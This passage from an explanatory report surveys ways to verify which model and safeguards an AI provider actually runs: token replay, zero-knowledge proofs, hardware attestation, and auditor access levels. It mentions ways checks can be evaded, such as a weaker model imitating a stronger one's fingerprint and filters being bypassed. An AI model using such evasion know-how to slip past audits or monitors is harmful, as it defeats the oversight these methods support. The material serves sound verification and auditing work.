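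These methods work best against a provider who isn't trying to defeat them. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) considers a provider that fine-tunes a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, which also undermines Gao's test. If the model is closed, the caller also has no trusted copy to compare against. Comparing today's answers with last month's can reveal a change, but not whether last month's model was the right one.

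### Replaying an answer with the same weights

Someone who does have the weights can check individual tokens. Many engines sample by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total:

chosen token = the i that maximises z_i + T g_i

The noise g_i depends only on the random seed. If the provider reveals the seed, a verifier can reproduce the noise and predict almost every token. For example, the logits for "Queens", "New" and "Far" might be 2, 1 and 0, with a temperature of 1 and noise of 0.1, 1.5 and 0.3. The totals are then 2.1, 2.5 and 0.3, so the engine should output "New". If the provider's answer has "Queens" instead, its total is 0.4 below that of "New", a far larger gap than rounding would normally cause.

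*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) averages these gaps over many tokens. In its tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect a model compressed to 4 bits, though detecting smaller deviations took thousands. On one model, the simplest version of the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the provider and verifier used different GPUs. The replay covers the sampling rule as well as the weights, so it could in principle also expose an undisclosed logits processor.

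A variant compares compressed activations instead of tokens and can detect 4-bit compression from only two tokens. The provider has to save these activations during generation. Matching activations are also weaker evidence than matching tokens, because a provider could produce the text some other way and then run the right model over it to get the activations.

### What a cryptographic proof can establish

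A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it ran a computation without revealing the weights. The obstacle has been the time needed to produce the proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take over 18 days.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the work by checking a random sample of the computation after the model has answered. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is (1 − σ)^k. With half the computation wrong and 105 checks, the chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that could try 2⁶⁴ times would still have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of escaping detection, or one in two trillion.

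But the default settings may accept an answer even if just under half of the computation or the tokens are wrong. Lowering this limit on errors to 10% raises the number of checks across three categories from 315 to 2,073, and a proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. In a mode with only 153 checks, a proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds on a GPU. That model is far smaller than commercial models, and the work is a preprint by a single researcher.

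Even a perfect proof of this kind would not cover the safeguards discussed in earlier sections. Song's version excludes external classifiers, though a provider could publish a separate commitment for one. The proof can show that the provider used the hidden system prompt it committed to, but not that the prompt contains sensible safety instructions.

### What hardware attestation can establish

Hardware attestation lets a customer use a signature from the chip to verify which software a machine loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the processor isolates a virtual machine, measures the software loaded at launch and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature before sending any data. The hardware also encrypts the prompt, activations, KV cache and answer, so the company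 that owns the machine can't read them.

A signed measurement is useful only if the customer knows what the measured software does. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft addresses this on Azure by publishing a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, runtime and system prompt. If the measured software includes a streaming classifier and the code that acts on it, the customer can confirm that the classifier is part of the service. This is better evidence that a safeguard ran than any test of the model's answers.

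This protection slows inference modestly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an H100 with and without it, and found that it reduced throughput by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request.

Customers have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. They also have to trust anyone with physical access to the machine, because *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that designs have tended to give up resistance to physical attack for speed. This matters when the customer is worried about the provider itself and the provider owns the data centre. Song adds that NVIDIA's system does not cover other companies' AI chips, such as Google's TPUs.

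Zhou and colleagues found that customers could not, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against providers. The provider has to install them, and one that intends to substitute a cheaper model has little reason to. Large customers and regulators could demand attestation, but an individual developer can use only the statistical tests.

### What auditors need to see

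*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that an outside auditor needs more access than an ordinary caller. An auditor who can only send prompts has to search for failures by trial and error, whereas one with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that a model's refusals normally hide. An auditor with access to the separate parts of a system can tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. The difference matters because a model that depends entirely on its filter becomes dangerous once someone bypasses it.

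Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results. Auditors can use these to work out where to look for problems, which they may not be able to do even with full access to the finished model.

Developers have a serious security objection to wider access, because it creates more ways for the weights to leak, and a leaked copy would lack every external safeguard. Even access to logits has exposed part of a commercial model. Structured access partly answers the objection by running the auditor's code on the developer's machines and releasing only approved results. NDIF already works in much this way for open models. Casper and colleagues also suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises and legal penalties for leaks. These measures address most of the objection, but an auditor who depends on the developer's machines also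 has to trust that they hold the right model.

The model an auditor examines may also differ from the one customers later use. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to link the two without publishing the weights. An automated auditor runs a benchmark inside protected hardware and certifies the score for a weight file, which it identifies by a digest (a short code calculated from the file). The customer-facing server, whose code is public, calculates the digest of the weights it has loaded and includes it in its own attestation. If the digests match, the customer knows that the server is using the audited weights.

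Most arrangements are less technical. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Researchers can also ask through Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program to keep using Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic has retired for everyone else. Early or continued access helps evaluators repeat tests but doesn't by itself include activations or weights.

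Vauban's documentation sets out which conclusions each level of access can support. The last column applies its list to invented findings about a safeguard.

| Access | Supported conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from one version | How the model behaved in this test | The service refused 98 of 100 harmful requests |
| Answers from two versions | Observed behaviour changed | Refusals fell from 98 to 91 after an update |
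| Logprobs | Token probabilities shifted in these cases | Refusal openings became less likely, though the answers stayed the same |
| Weights and activations | Internal signals correlate with behaviour | A probe's score rises before the model refuses |
| Original and modified weights | How the modification changed behaviour and internals | Fine-tuning weakened the signal in the middle layers and reduced refusals |

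Vauban recommends that every report state what kind of access each finding is based on. An auditor who saw only the service's answers should therefore write that the service refused, not that its classifier worked.

The number of tests also limits what an auditor can claim. If a service refuses all n harmful test requests, the highest plausible failure rate p at the 95% confidence level satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n. After 300 refusals in a row, the auditor can say that the service probably fails on fewer than 1% of similar requests. Lowering that figure to 0.1% would take about 3,000 refusals in a row. Neither result covers a new kind of jailbreak or a version of the service that the provider installs later.
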